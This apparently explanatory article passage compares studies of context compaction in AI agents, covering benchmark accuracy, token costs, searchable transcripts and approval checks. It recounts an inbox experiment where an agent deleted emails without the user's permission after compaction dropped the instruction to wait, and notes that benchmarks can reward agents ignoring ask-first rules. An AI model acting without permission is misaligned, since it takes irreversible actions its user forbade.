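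Across all the thresholds tested, compaction changed Opus's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points and GPT's by between −3.3 and +4.4. Even single-action compaction did little harm, with Opus scoring 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT 82.4%. Smaller open models were less robust. On SWE-bench Verified at the 12,000-token threshold, Qwen 3.6 27B fell only from 68.6% to 65.0%, but Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its long-winded output left little room to make progress between compactions.

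Some of the improvements probably have nothing to do with compaction. GPT gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with a threshold of 36,000 tokens, but more than half of its runs never reached that threshold. The full histories were also short for a study of long contexts, with a median of 18,000 tokens for GPT on this benchmark and 32,000 for Opus. The benchmarks therefore contain few conversations as long as the one in the inbox experiment.

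### What short contexts save

Cost is another argument for compaction. In Belcak and colleagues' measurements, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. They also estimated what Opus and GPT would cost if providers passed such savings on, assuming that a token in a 16,000-token window would cost a fifth of the list price. Compaction cut the estimated cost of the long tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

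At the prices customers pay, the result is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified with the 12,000-token threshold, Opus's bill fell from $420 to $313, but GPT's rose from $168 to $203. GPT wrote 2.2 million more tokens, partly for the summaries, at $20 per million. It reread 54 million fewer tokens from the cache, but these cost only $0.40 per million. When customers pay a flat price per token, most of the savings from short contexts go to the provider.

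### Whether the two findings conflict

The studies differ in what the agent still receives after compaction. Belcak and colleagues' program supplies the original task again every time, word for word. In the inbox experiment, the agent continued from the summary alone. If it had received the user's first message again, it would have had the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Repeating the first message wouldn't preserve a rule that the user adds later in the conversation.

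SWE-bench and ConPact also measure success differently. SWE-bench counts a task as solved if the finished program passes its tests, so an agent could ignore an instruction to ask before changing a file and still get full marks. ConPact scores only whether the agent follows the rule. An agent can therefore do well on one and badly on the other with the same summary, like an assistant that cleans up the inbox perfectly but without permission.

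τ²-bench comes closest to bridging the gap, since the agent talks to a customer and has to follow explicit policies, and compaction didn't lower its scores. The policies probably stood in the instructions, which compaction leaves alone. What the customer said had to survive in the summary, and evidently enough of it did for these tasks.

Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that compaction can lose "crucial user preferences" when a person works alongside an agent. They found that the best summaries were briefs for the remaining work, with a nearly exact copy of the task, rather than faithful accounts of what had happened. Wang and colleagues' list of constraints applies the same idea to instructions that arrive later. The results are compatible, because a good model can work from a short summary if the user's instructions are kept separately.

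### What a searchable transcript solves

If the program also keeps the full transcript and lets the model search it, as Belcak and colleagues suggest, compaction no longer destroys anything. This works fairly well for facts that someone asks about. In *LANTERN*'s test on real conversations, the best version of its search recovered 78% of specific facts, compared with 63% for summaries of the same length. Finding a fact didn't guarantee a right answer, though. Four commercial models answered 36% of the questions correctly after compaction alone and 45% with the recovered text.

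When a search returns old messages as text, the model also has to process them again. Chai and colleagues avoid this by storing the key-value cache of old text in ordinary memory or on disk and loading the relevant blocks back. On long programming tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 48.4% of the time with this method and 43.8% with compaction alone. Only someone who runs the model can do this, and the system still has to choose the right blocks.

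As with MemGPT's search, neither method reliably retrieves a side constraint that the latest message doesn't refer to. EshAlora's chat also shows that the archive has to be complete and readable when the model needs it.

For actions that can't be undone, a program can enforce the rule itself. In the inbox experiment, the delete function ran as soon as the agent called it. If the function had required the user to press a button first, the agent couldn't have deleted any emails without approval, even after it lost the instruction. But developers can build such checks only for actions they foresee, and too many approval requests teach people to click without reading. Following a request to see the price of the set menu would still depend on the text the model receives.
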